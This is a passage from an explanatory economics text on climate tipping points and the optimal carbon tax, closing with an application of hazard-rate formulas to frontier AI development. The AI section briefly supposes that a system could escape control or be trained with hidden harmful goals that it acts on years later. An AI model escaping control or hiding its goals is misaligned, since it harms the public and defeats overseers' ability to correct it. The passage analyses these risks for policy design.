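
The chance of crossing the threshold is zero if the temperature does not rise. In the main version, the threshold is at most 4.27 degrees above the temperature of 1900. Warming from 1.0 to 1.1 degrees then carries a risk of $0.1/3.27$, or 3.1 percent, while warming from 3.0 to 3.1 degrees carries a risk of $0.1/1.27$, or 7.9 percent. The second step is riskier because a threshold that has not been crossed by 3.0 degrees must lie in the much smaller range that remains.

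### How the threat enters the tax

In this model, one more unit of emissions $E$ has a future cost with three parts:

$$b\left\{-\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial E} + \underbrace{h\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial E}-\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial E}\right]}_{\text{differential welfare impact}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial h}{\partial E}\,(V_1-V_2)}_{\text{marginal hazard effect}}\right\}$$

The *marginal hazard effect* is the hazard premium for the current year, which is the added chance of tipping multiplied by the loss. Near 1 degree of warming, each extra degree adds 31 percentage points to the chance of tipping, and near 3 degrees it adds 79. If temperature is not rising, a little more warming that stays below the previous peak adds nothing to that chance.

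The *differential welfare impact* accounts for how much more or less harm emissions do after tipping than before. It resembles van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's raising-the-stakes part, but counts only this difference. It is usually positive for the climate, though it can be negative in other settings. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted country that expects its creditors to forgive part of its debt after a crisis. Borrowing more makes a crisis more likely, but the country would have to repay only a fraction of the extra debt if one came, which makes borrowing cheaper.

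The first term, $-\partial V_1/\partial E$, also includes part of the threat's effect on the tax. Warming lags behind emissions, so a ton emitted today mostly affects the chance of tipping in later years, and the slope of $V_1$ already includes that effect. In the simulations, this effect is the largest part of what the threat adds to the tax. The current year's marginal hazard effect is the second largest, and the current year's differential welfare impact is negligible.

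### Taxes and peak warming

Without tipping points, the optimal tax in 2015 is about 10 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. The strongest feedback tipping point raises it to 13.50 dollars, and the strongest carbon sink tipping point raises it to 14 dollars. The effect on peak warming is easier to see because the extra abatement adds up over more than a century. The last column of the table applies the hazard rule to the peak temperatures, starting from the model's 0.73 degrees of warming in 2005.

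| Possible tipping point | Peak warming | Peak carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Chance of ever crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 3.3°C | 637 | 73% |
| Climate sensitivity rises to 4 | 3.0°C | 592 | 64% |
| Climate sensitivity rises to 6 | 2.8°C | 560 | 58% |
| Sinks weaken by 25% | 3.2°C | 617 | 70% |
| Sinks weaken by 75% | 3.0°C | 588 | 64% |

Even under the strictest of these policies, tipping is more likely than not. The temperatures are the peaks if warming never reaches the threshold, and the policy would change if it did.

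The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), reports the same maximum reduction of half a degree in peak warming. It also emphasizes that the threat raises the tax by more as time passes.

Of the two kinds of tipping point, weaker carbon sinks have their largest percentage effect on the tax shortly after 2050, and stronger feedbacks have theirs shortly after 2100. The loss from stronger feedbacks grows as carbon accumulates, because a sharp cut in emissions can prevent most of the extra warming while there is still little carbon in the air, but the warming is unavoidable once there is a lot. Weaker sinks are harmful even early on, because land and oceans may then release carbon for a while whatever people do about emissions.

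These results depend heavily on the upper bound, for which there is little evidence. Lowering it to 3 degrees raises the 2015 tax to as much as 16.50 dollars and keeps peak warming just above 2.5 degrees. Raising it toward 9 degrees brings the tax back toward its level without tipping points, because a higher bound makes each step of warming less risky and makes it more likely that the world never reaches the threshold. In the main version, that chance is already 27 percent if warming peaks at 3.3 degrees. Lemoine and Traeger expect a stronger effect on policy if several tipping points threaten at once.

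Tsur and Zemel's resting points nearly disappear in Lemoine and Traeger's full climate model. Without the model's delay between emissions and warming, the best policy holds temperature constant for most of the next century at the highest level that has proved safe. With the delay, temperature peaks only after carbon dioxide concentration has begun to fall. Keeping it there would then require higher emissions, which are usually not worth their cost, so temperature rises, peaks and falls without a long pause. Abatement drops once warming stops, because emissions no longer carry an immediate risk of tipping.

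The delay also makes a threshold harder to avoid. Warming continues for some time after the concentration of carbon dioxide stabilizes, so the world can still cross the threshold years later.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

The upper bound on the threshold and the even spread of probability below it are guesses, so the probabilities are themselves uncertain. *Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of this kind of uncertainty, beyond the ordinary dislike of risk. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on a fair coin than on a coin of unknown bias. Lemoine and Traeger show that ambiguity aversion can lower, rather than raise, the carbon tax such a person would want.

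They represent ambiguity aversion with a function $w$ that rises less and less steeply. The planner averages $w(V_1)$ and $w(V_2)$ instead of the values themselves, then converts the result back into a single value $V_e$. This multiplies the marginal hazard effect by

$$\frac{w(V_1)-w(V_2)}{(V_1-V_2)\,w'(V_e)}$$

Suppose $w$ is the square root, $V_1$ is 100 and $V_2$ is 25. The multiplier is then $(4-2h)/3$. If the chance of tipping is close to zero, an ambiguity-averse planner would pay a third more than an ambiguity-neutral one to reduce that chance slightly. At a chance of 50 percent, the two would pay the same, and at 90 percent the ambiguity-averse planner would pay 27 percent less. When tipping is that likely, the ambiguity-averse planner would rather save resources for the bad outcome than spend them on making it slightly less likely.

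Ambiguity aversion also makes the planner give more weight to the harm that emissions do after tipping and less to the harm they do before it. In the climate model, the lower weight on harm before tipping is often the more important change, and it lowers the tax.

The chance of tipping in any one year is small, so the higher marginal hazard effect outweighs this reduction, but the net increase in the tax is modest. Even extreme ambiguity aversion raises the tax by only 6 percent in 2015 and 12 percent in 2050 for the middle version of the feedback tipping point, and by 6 and 7 percent for the middle version of weaker sinks. The final version of the analysis, published separately as *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also finds that ambiguity aversion raises the tax.

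*The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026) estimates a larger effect from a different comparison, between a world where nobody can assign probabilities to a tipping point and one where people have complete information about it. The lack of information raises the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton, by 12 to 50 percent. Discovering the tipping point early reduces this premium by only 9 percent, so waiting for better science is a poor substitute for cutting emissions.

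### Learning from the absence of disaster

People may also be unsure whether a dangerous shift is possible at all. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018), a hidden feature of the climate determines whether warming can cause a large and lasting fall in productivity. At first, the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that none will happen, because there has been too little warming. As the world approaches temperatures at which a disaster could happen, the carbon price should grow faster than the economy. If the world reaches those temperatures and no disaster happens, people become more optimistic, and the price should grow more slowly than the economy or even fall.

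Such optimism builds slowly. Suppose people initially think it 50 percent likely that the climate is the dangerous kind, in which a disaster has a 1 percent chance of striking each year. After 50 years without a disaster, they should still think the dangerous kind 38 percent likely. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, it will be 2.7 times as large by then, so a carbon price proportional to both the size of the economy and the probability of danger would still double.

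Gerlagh and Liski reach a similar conclusion after calibrating the beliefs, the speed of learning and the size of the loss to earlier climate models. They consider a disaster equivalent to losing about 10 percent of output at 3 degrees of warming. The carbon price grows roughly as fast as the economy for the next 100 years. This result would change only if people ruled out severe damage orders of magnitude faster than the calibration implies. The model supports stopping carbon emissions by the end of the century only if the possible loss is about ten times the central estimates in the literature.

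For convenience, their model assumes that climate losses are proportional to income, which ties the price closely to economic growth. It also leaves out the most extreme disasters. The finding that learning is slow relative to growth does not determine how high the price should start.

### Crossing a threshold without noticing

In Tsur and Zemel's model and in Lemoine and Traeger's, people know at once when they have crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié argue that this fits most real cases badly. The Greenland ice sheet might have passed its threshold in the 1970s, and nobody would know yet because melting takes so long. They therefore add a random delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe, and people in their model see only the catastrophe.

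Liski and Salanié define the *legacy of the past* as the probability that people have already crossed the threshold, given that the catastrophe has not yet happened. If pollution jumps from 0 to 20 in the earlier example, where the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 50, the legacy is at first 40 percent. If the average delay is 20 years and pollution doesn't rise any further, the legacy falls to 20 percent after 20 years without a catastrophe and 8 percent after 40. A society that reached the same stock long ago is therefore probably safer than one that reached it last year.

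When it is optimal to let pollution rise to some level and then stop there for good, that level satisfies a condition that combines both kinds of model:

$$\text{gain from one more unit} = \frac{k}{k+\rho}\left[(1-\pi)\,\lambda(P)\,D(P) + \pi\,D'(P)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the legacy, $1/k$ is the average delay and $D(P)$ is the loss from the catastrophe. If people are sure they haven't crossed the threshold, only the risk of crossing it matters. If they are sure they have, all they can do is limit the loss by having less pollution when the catastrophe comes.

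In the example, the gain equals the expected loss at a stock of 21.2 when the legacy is zero. This is higher than the 19.7 without a delay, because a later loss counts for less. When the legacy is 100 percent, the best stock is 18.1, the same as under a fixed hazard of 5 percent a year, because a catastrophe already on its way with an average delay of 20 years is equivalent to that hazard.

A high legacy calls for more caution here, because 18.1 is lower than 21.2. After a rapid rise in pollution, the best response may be to cut it sharply in case the catastrophe is already coming, then let it rise again if nothing happens. Pollution eventually returns to at least the level where the cuts began. The tax would start high and then fall, even with no change in preferences or technology.

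The opposite happens if lower pollution when the catastrophe strikes would hardly reduce the loss. A high legacy is then a reason to pollute more, because people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. Whether recent recklessness should make a society more or less careful therefore depends on how much it can still limit the damage.

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) finds a similar fatalism in a model where the stock can never fall and crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of catastrophe without anyone noticing. Survival suggests that the threshold is still ahead, which strengthens the case for caution. But as the stock approaches the highest level at which the threshold could lie, people become almost certain that they have already crossed it. Caution is then unlikely to prevent a crossing, so the best policy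 relaxes. This final relaxation would not occur if people noticed the crossing immediately.

Such policies require good judgment about a danger nobody can observe. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, consider officials who see the current stock but hold biased beliefs about the risk. They find that a cap on early actions can improve welfare by limiting the officials' discretion.

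Perceptions can also make policy unstable. *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, by Tankov and De Angelis, presents a model in which nobody knows how much carbon the world can emit before tipping, and measurements of whether it has tipped are noisy. People are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point but fear the climate risks that follow it. The best policy in the model alternates between strict and lax periods as the perceived probability of having tipped rises and falls.

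## How large the premium is in calibrated climate models

Calculating the hazard premium requires the marginal hazard, the loss from the shift and a discount rate for that loss. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw assumed a hazard of 2.5 percent a year at the 2010 carbon level to get their taxes of 55 and 71 dollars. Models that base the hazard on climate scientists' judgments use rates only a tenth to a quarter as high, even after 2 degrees of warming. The threat of tipping still raises the tax in these models, by about half in one and more than threefold in another.

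### From an expert survey to a hazard rate

The most widely used hazard rates come from a survey published in 2009 by Kriegler and colleagues, who asked climate scientists how likely several parts of the climate system were to tip by 2200 under three ranges of future temperature. Fifty-two responded. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues converted the answers into a hazard rate in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points calls for strict climate policy*, using five events: a reorganization of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a stronger El Niño.

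In the middle temperature range, the world warms by about 3 degrees between 2000 and 2200. The experts' answers imply a chance of at least one event between 37 and 100 percent. Lontzek and colleagues cut off the top of this range and took the midpoint, 64 percent. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of $-\ln(0.36)$, or about 1.02. They assumed that the hazard is zero up to 1 degree of warming since 1900 and rises linearly with further warming. Dividing 1.02 by the roughly 400 degree-years of warming above that first degree by 2200 gives a hazard of 0.25 percent a year per degree.

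For the average expert, the low temperature range gives 0.30 percent and the high range 0.25 percent. These similar values give some support to a linear hazard over a quadratic one, at least as a description of what experts believe. The estimates vary much more between experts than between temperature ranges. In the low range, the optimistic answers imply 0.10 percent and the pessimistic ones 0.53 percent.

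The same survey can also support a higher rate. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek gave each event its own hazard in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*. In the middle temperature range, the average expert put the chance of tipping by 2200 at 52 percent for Greenland, 48 percent for the Amazon, 34 percent for West Antarctica, 22 percent for the Atlantic and 19 percent for El Niño. If the five events are independent, the chance of at least one is 90 percent instead of 64 percent. The separate hazards add up to 0.57 percent a year per degree, more than twice the rate in the single-event model.

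### One tipping event

Lontzek and colleagues put their hazard rate into DSICE, a version of Nordhaus's DICE model with random events. Tipping lowers world output by 10 percent, and the loss builds up evenly over 50 years. The chance that tipping has begun is about 13.5 percent by 2100 and 48 percent by 2200. This threat raises the optimal tax in 2005 from 10 to 15 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, and the higher tax delays the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234.

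Further model runs used losses of 2.5 to 20 percent that take 5 to 500 years to develop. Doubling the loss roughly doubles the added tax, and a slower loss lowers it. A fast, severe loss more than triples the total tax.

The added tax grows by 0.8 percent a year, half as fast as the tax without tipping. Lontzek and colleagues conclude that society should discount tipping damage at a low rate, because cutting emissions works like insurance. But the added tax would tend to grow more slowly even if society discounted both kinds of damage at the same rate. Ordinary damage in DICE rises with the square of temperature, so each further degree does more harm than the last, while a linear hazard rises by the same amount with each degree.

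Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, also changed the preferences, using *Epstein–Zin preferences*, which separate the dislike of risk from the dislike of uneven consumption over time. The paper sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at 1.5 and risk aversion at 10, compared with 0.5 and 2 in DICE. Its hazard of tipping is 0.35 percent a year per degree of warming, roughly the average of opinions in the literature. The eventual loss averages 5 percent of output, but its exact size is unknown until tipping begins. The loss then grows in stages of random length over about 50 years. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) still describes this design as the model's benchmark.

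The resulting social cost of carbon is 52 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, which equals the optimal tax as long as some emissions remain. The paper describes this as a fivefold increase over the 10 dollars in a model without tipping, but that model also assumes different preferences. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no tipping, the paper's results give 26 dollars, so the threat of tipping only doubles the cost.

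The elasticity matters because people in the model get richer. With consumption per person growing by 1.3 percent a year and pure time preference of 1.5 percent, a dollar lost a century from now counts for less than 2 cents today at an elasticity of 0.5, but about 9 cents at 1.5. Tipping losses come late, so a higher elasticity increases their weight more than that of ordinary damage. The threat of tipping adds about 40 percent to the cost at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 100 percent at 1.5.

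The paper also adds long-lasting random swings in economic growth. With these swings, the cost is 17 dollars without the threat of tipping and 34 dollars with it, so the threat again doubles the cost.

### Events that affect one another

The later model by Cai, Lenton and Lontzek has five events instead of one and uses a newer version of DICE. It takes its hazards from the survey and the duration of each change from research on the relevant physical system.

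| Event | Hazard per year, per degree above 1 | Years to full effect | Final loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 0.063% | 50 | 15% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.188% | 1,500 | 10% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.104% | 500 | 5% |
| Amazon rainforest | 0.163% | 50 | 5% |
| El Niño | 0.053% | 50 | 10% |

The loss estimates have the weakest basis, and the paper calls them the most debatable part of its design. All five events together would eventually reduce output by 38 percent, but because they are unlikely and would unfold slowly, the expected loss in 2100 is about 0.5 percent.

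Switching to Epstein–Zin preferences raises the social cost of carbon in 2010 from 15 to 36 dollars, and adding the risk of tipping raises it to 116 dollars. The optimal policy ends emissions by mid-century, keeps warming below 1.5 degrees, and lowers the chance of at least one tipping event by 2100 from 46 to 11 percent.

Interactions between the events contribute only $7 of the $116, but they can change the tax a great deal after one event has tipped. Tipping usually lowers the tax because there is one less event to prevent. But if Greenland's ice sheet tips, the Atlantic circulation becomes more likely to fail, and the tax jumps because society has more reason to protect the circulation. If the circulation then fails too, the tax drops sharply.

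Greenland has the highest hazard of the five, but most of its damage lies so far in the future that discounting removes it. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) reports that Nordhaus (2019) also found that Greenland adds little to the social cost of climate change. His estimate agrees with the five-event model when the interactions are left out.

In *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) extended their threshold model to three events. In one, climate sensitivity rises from 3 to 5 degrees. In another, carbon sinks weaken by half. In the third, damage starts to rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square. Each change takes effect immediately. For the hazard, they assumed that each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 7.8 degrees, and they chose that limit so that the first event would come at 2.5 degrees on average.

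Together, the three threats raise the optimal tax in 2015 from 5.70 to 11 dollars and lower peak warming from almost 4 degrees to just under 3. Steeper damage alone adds 2.40 dollars, higher climate sensitivity alone adds 1.50, and weaker sinks alone add 1.10. The combined increase is 5 percent larger than the sum of the separate increases in 2015 and 30 percent larger in 2050. If the threats did not interact, the combined increase would be smaller than the sum, because a tax that helps to avoid one event also helps to avoid the others.

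Cai and colleagues find an eightfold increase instead of a doubling. They attribute the larger increase to both the preferences they assume and the way they model the events, but their sensitivity tests suggest that it comes mainly from the preferences. With DICE's original preferences, their five events raise the cost from 15 to 28 dollars, a factor of 1.9, which is the same factor that Lemoine and Traeger find with three events. The match is partly luck, because the two designs are so different, but it suggests that the events themselves explain little of the gap.

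### Expected loss and the cost of risk

These studies compare a world that might pass a tipping point with one that can't. Taconet, Guivarch and Pottier (2021), in *Social Cost of Carbon Under Stochastic Tipping Points*, object that the comparison mixes two effects. A possible loss of 10 percent makes the future both worse on average and more uncertain. Even a planner who didn't mind risk would pay to avoid the worse average.

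The hazard premium includes both effects, so it differs from a *risk premium*, which is only the extra amount people will pay because an outcome is uncertain.

To separate the two, Taconet and colleagues replace the random event with a certain loss equal to its average. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the damage before and after tipping, and $p(E)$ the probability of having tipped when emissions are $E$. The average damage is

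$$\tilde d(E) = d_1(E) + p(E)\,[d_2(E)-d_1(E)]$$

In a simple one-period model, if the loss is small, the social cost of carbon is approximately

$$\tilde d'(E) + \frac{R}{2C}\,V'(E), \qquad V = p\,(1-p)\,(d_2-d_1)^2$$

Here $R$ is relative risk aversion, $C$ is consumption and $V$ is the variance of damage. The first term is the expected loss from another unit of emissions, and the second is the cost of pure risk.

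If tipping has probability $p$ and would reduce consumption by a share $\delta$, risk adds $R\delta(1-2p)/2$ to each dollar of expected tipping loss, where $R$ is risk aversion. With risk aversion of 2, a 10 percent loss and a 10 percent chance of tipping, it adds 8 cents to each dollar. If tipping is more likely than not, the term is negative, because further emissions then make the outcome more certain.

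The full model gives a similar result. Its threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 7 degrees, and crossing it immediately and permanently lowers productivity by 10 percent. The risk of crossing it raises the social cost of carbon from 34 to 103 dollars. If the random loss is replaced with a guaranteed loss of the same average size, the social cost of carbon is 97 dollars. Expected loss therefore accounts for 63 dollars of the 69-dollar increase.

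The same pattern appears in the five-event model. Raising risk aversion from 0.67 to 3.07, with the elasticity fixed at 1.5, adds only 12 dollars to a cost of 104 dollars. Taconet and colleagues suggest that many climate models respond little to risk aversion because most of them consider losses of 10 percent or less, for which the average loss is nearly all that matters.

Risk matters much more when the possible loss is large. When the catastrophe cuts productivity by 40 percent and risk aversion is 5, expected loss accounts for only a fifth of the social cost. In Bommier and colleagues' model, where nothing of value remains after the catastrophe, aversion to lifetime risk mattered about as much as a hundredfold increase in the hazard. So we can infer little about human extinction from a finding that risk hardly matters for a 10 percent loss.

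### Methane and carbon dioxide

Methane warms the planet strongly but decays quickly, whereas carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. Climate policy usually compares the two by their effect over 100 years. If warming could trigger a tipping point, the comparison also depends on when each gas raises that risk.

Suppose that the hazard of tipping is 0.25 percent a year for each degree of warming above the first, that tipping can happen repeatedly, and that each event reduces output by 10 percent, with the loss starting after 50 years and reaching its full size after 100. A year of extra warming then has the same expected cost, as a share of income, however hot the world is. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the tipping risk from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 costs about 22 dollars. The risk from the amount of methane that the 100-year comparison treats as equal costs about 26 dollars.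 The two costs would be the same at a discount rate of around 1 percent.

If tipping can happen only once, a hotter future lowers the cost of emissions today because the event is more likely to happen anyway before today's emissions can make a difference. Compared with the case of repeated events, the initial cost of carbon dioxide is 7 percent lower if warming peaks early and 13 percent lower if it continues for longer. Once temperatures have stabilized, the reductions are 2 and 41 percent, respectively. If the tax followed this cost, a lower tax could lead to more warming and so to a still lower tax.

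A hazard that rises with the square of temperature has the opposite effect, because each further degree adds more risk in a hotter world.

When the tipping threshold is unknown, emissions add to the danger only if they raise peak temperature. Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, finds that the part of the carbon tax that reflects this danger falls to zero by the end of the peak, and that emissions can rebound. Methane released shortly before the peak does much of its warming at the peak, so its cost relative to carbon dioxide can be more than three times what the 100-year comparison implies. Methane released much earlier will mostly have decayed by the peak.

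The balance shifts toward carbon dioxide if tipping makes later warming more harmful, because much of today's carbon dioxide will still be in the air after tipping but today's methane will not.

### Which inputs explain the spread

The table compares the main results in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. The two taxes in each pair are calculated with the same preferences, one with the threat and one without it.

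| Study | Source of the hazard | Effect of tipping | Years to full effect | Tax without threat | Tax with threat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lontzek and colleagues | Expert survey | 10% loss | 50 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, one event | Opinions in the literature | 5% loss on average | About 50 | 26 | 52 | 2.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, five events | Expert survey | 5–15% loss each | 50–1,500 | 36 | 116 | 3.2 |
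| Lemoine and Traeger, three events | Assumption | Changes in climate and damage | 0 | 5.70 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Taconet and colleagues | Assumption | 10% loss | 0 | 34 | 103 | 3.0 |

The ratios are more informative than the dollar amounts because the studies use different versions of DICE and different starting years. Titton's 2026 estimate measures the cost of lacking information about a tipping point rather than the cost of the threat itself, so it does not replace any of the other estimates.

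Lontzek and colleagues assume the same 10 percent loss, time preference and risk aversion as Taconet and colleagues. Yet the threat raises the tax by half in the first model and triples it in the second. Timing probably explains much of the difference. In Taconet and colleagues' model, the loss is immediate and temperature responds to emissions without DICE's long delay, so a ton emitted today does harm much sooner.

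Cai, Judd and Lontzek ran 2,430 combinations of inputs, so one input can be changed at a time. In the reference case below, the hazard is 0.25 percent a year per degree, tipping leads to a known loss of 10 percent over 200 years, the elasticity is 1.5, and risk aversion is 10.

| Change from the reference case | Tax added by the threat of tipping |
|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 4 |
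| Loss of 2.5% | 5 |
| Full effect after 5 years | 74 |
| Hazard of 0.45% | 45 |
| Risk aversion of 0.5 | 21 |
| Uncertain size of loss, with the same average | 35 |

The elasticity and the size of the loss matter most, followed by the speed of the change. The hazard has a smaller effect, partly because the paper varies it less than the experts' answers would allow, and partly because raising it by 80 percent adds only about 60 percent to this part of the tax. More surveys of climate scientists could narrow the range for the hazard and the speed. They would help less with the loss, which depends on how economies would cope with changes they have never experienced, and with the elasticity, which describes people's preferences.

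## Applying the formulas to AI capability

Climate modelers can base a hazard rate on expert surveys and on the physics of ice sheets and ocean currents. AI researchers have been surveyed too, but nobody has a theory that links the level of capability to the level of danger. But the formula for the hazard premium works for any hazard function, so one can still calculate the tax implied by a particular belief about the danger. To do this, each part of the pollution model needs a counterpart in AI development.

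### Capability in place of pollution

| Pollution model | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Emission | A gain in capability at the frontier |
| Pollution stock $P$ | Frontier capability $A$, the level of the most capable system |
| Hazard rate $h(P)$ | Hazard rate $h(A)$ of an AI catastrophe |
| Abatement | Safety research |
| Natural decay | None |

Researchers can measure frontier capability at least roughly, but the hazard function $h(A)$ is a matter of judgment. A capability index from the research group Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

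Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a hazard rate that includes safety research:

$$\text{hazard rate} = \left[h(A) + k(A)\,\dot A\right]e^{-S}$$

The two terms in brackets are the danger of having a system of capability $A$ and the danger of advancing beyond it. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models and for making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Adding 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard. Unlike abatement, which prevents a particular emission, safety knowledge keeps protecting people from every later system. Gan builds a scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a month of safety research at a lab's usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, though nobody has measured the real figure.

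Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described AI risk in ways that fit this kind of hazard function. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up, which in Gan's terms means letting $S$ grow relative to $A$. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

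In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which makes most sense if high capability is dangerous in itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied to Amodei on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. All of them treat the hazard as endogenous, but none gives a number for $h'(A)$, which is needed to set a tax.

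### Where the correspondence breaks down

The decay rate in the tax formula is zero for AI capability, because knowledge of how to build a capable system does not decay as pollution does. At an effective discount rate of 2.1 percent, a unit of capability therefore counts for 48 years, compared with 24 years for a unit of pollution that decays at 2 percent a year.

Because capability doesn't decay, its steady state also differs from that of pollution. An economy can keep its pollution constant while still emitting, but frontier capability stays constant only if progress stops. The long-run question for AI is therefore at what level of capability to stop, rather than how much to emit each year.

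The stock of AI capability produces benefits as well as danger. A power station gets energy from a ton of coal once, and the pollution left behind does only harm. An AI advance keeps producing benefits, and OpenAI mentions faster scientific discovery, help in finding treatments for diseases and better defense against cyberattacks. The calculation therefore has to compare a lasting gain with a lasting hazard.

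Some of the gain from AI may be protection from other catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that the same state of technology can make it easier to engineer pathogens and to develop vaccines. The tax should depend on the slope of the total hazard, including any dangers that AI reduces. If an advance removes more danger than it adds, the optimal tax on it is negative.

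The amount of risk AI could offset in this way depends on the size of the other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites an estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or about 0.001 percent a year. If AI added a hazard of 0.01 percentage points a year, an advance that eliminated this nuclear risk would offset only a tenth of it.

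Finally, every ton of carbon dioxide adds to the stock, whoever emits it, but a lab that only catches up with the leader does not raise frontier capability. It may still add danger by putting a powerful system in more hands.

The leading labs are also few enough that each takes its own effect on the hazard into account, unlike the households in Tsur and Zemel's market. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, so each lab bears part of the danger that its own speed adds. But these stakes are small compared with the loss to everyone else, which the labs in the model do not count, so nearly all of the harm remains external.

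Competition makes it hard to say how much danger one lab adds. According to Amodei's November essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival would have made the same advance three months later, the leader has added only three months of danger from the new system. A regulator who taxed each lab on that basis would charge far too little, because every lab could argue that a rival would soon have made the same advance. The regulator therefore has to treat the industry as a single source of danger when setting the tax.

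### State hazard and step hazard

The claim that each advance raises the chance of catastrophe can mean two things. A new system may be dangerous for as long as it exists, because on any day someone could misuse it or it could escape control. This risk, called *state hazard*, builds up with time. The danger may instead lie in making the advance, for example in training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Such *step hazard* builds up with capability gained.

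A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, traces the distinction to "state risk" and "step risk" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), although it notes some earlier mentions. Asteroids are a state risk because one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Bostrom regarded the arrival of superintelligence mainly as a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion post about the book, he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of that step. Under Gan's hazard rate, AI can pose both kinds of risk.

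The distinction determines what a slowdown achieves. Gan writes the cumulative hazard of going from capability $A_0$ to $A_1$, before any protection from safety research, as

$$H = \int_{A_0}^{A_1}\frac{h(A)}{\dot A}\,dA + \int_{A_0}^{A_1}k(A)\,dA$$

Halving the speed leaves the second term unchanged but doubles the first, because society spends twice as long at each level. Slowing down therefore reduces the total hazard only if people use the extra time to make systems safer.

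Permanently halting AI capability growth avoids all further step hazard, just as a world that stops warming cannot cross an unknown temperature threshold, but it does not end state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that catastrophe is inevitable if society stays forever at a level of technology with a positive hazard rate.

### The two taxes

Let $L = (V_1-V_2)/u'(c)$ be the loss from a catastrophe, measured in units of consumption. Suppose a lab raises frontier capability by one unit and progress then stops.

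With state hazard, the extra unit adds $h'(A)$ to the hazard rate in every later year, so the expected loss is $h'(A)L$ a year. Discounting this at the effective rate, as before, and adding up over all later years gives the tax:

$$\tau_{\text{state}} = \int_0^\infty h'(A)\,L\,e^{-(\rho+h)s}\,ds = \frac{h'(A)\,L}{\rho+h}$$

This is Tsur and Zemel's hazard tax with the decay rate set to zero.

With step hazard, the advance is a single gamble. If it causes a catastrophe with a small probability $k$, the expected loss is

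$$\tau_{\text{step}} = k\,L$$

Once the one-time risk has passed, the advance adds no further danger, so the tax on that risk doesn't include a sum over later years. An advance that carries both hazards is subject to both taxes.

Some dangers are hard to classify. For example, training might produce a system with hidden harmful goals that it acts on only years later. Training would then determine whether a catastrophe happens, but the catastrophe would come at a random later date, as in Liski and Salanié's model of delayed collapse. With an average delay of five years and an effective discount rate of 2.1 percent, the step tax would be about a tenth lower than if the catastrophe came immediately.

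Step hazard may also depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard rate proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$. Each unit of progress carries the same risk at any pace if $\zeta$ is 1, but doubling the pace doubles the risk per unit if $\zeta$ is 2. The tax per unit should be $\zeta L$ times the average risk per unit because, when $\zeta$ exceeds 1, a lab that speeds up makes all the progress under way at that time more dangerous.

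### When to stop

Suppose that one more unit of capability would raise consumption by $b$ a year forever. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, society's value at capability $A$ is

$$V(A) = \frac{u(c(A))}{\rho+h(A)}$$

Differentiating this and dividing by $u'(c)$ gives the net gain from one more unit under state hazard:

$$\frac{V'(A)}{u'(c)} = \frac{b - h'(A)\,L}{\rho+h(A)}$$

Society should stop when

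$$b = h'(A)\,L$$

Waiting another year for the next unit gives up a benefit of $b$ and avoids an expected loss of $h'(A)L$, and the two are equal at the stopping point.

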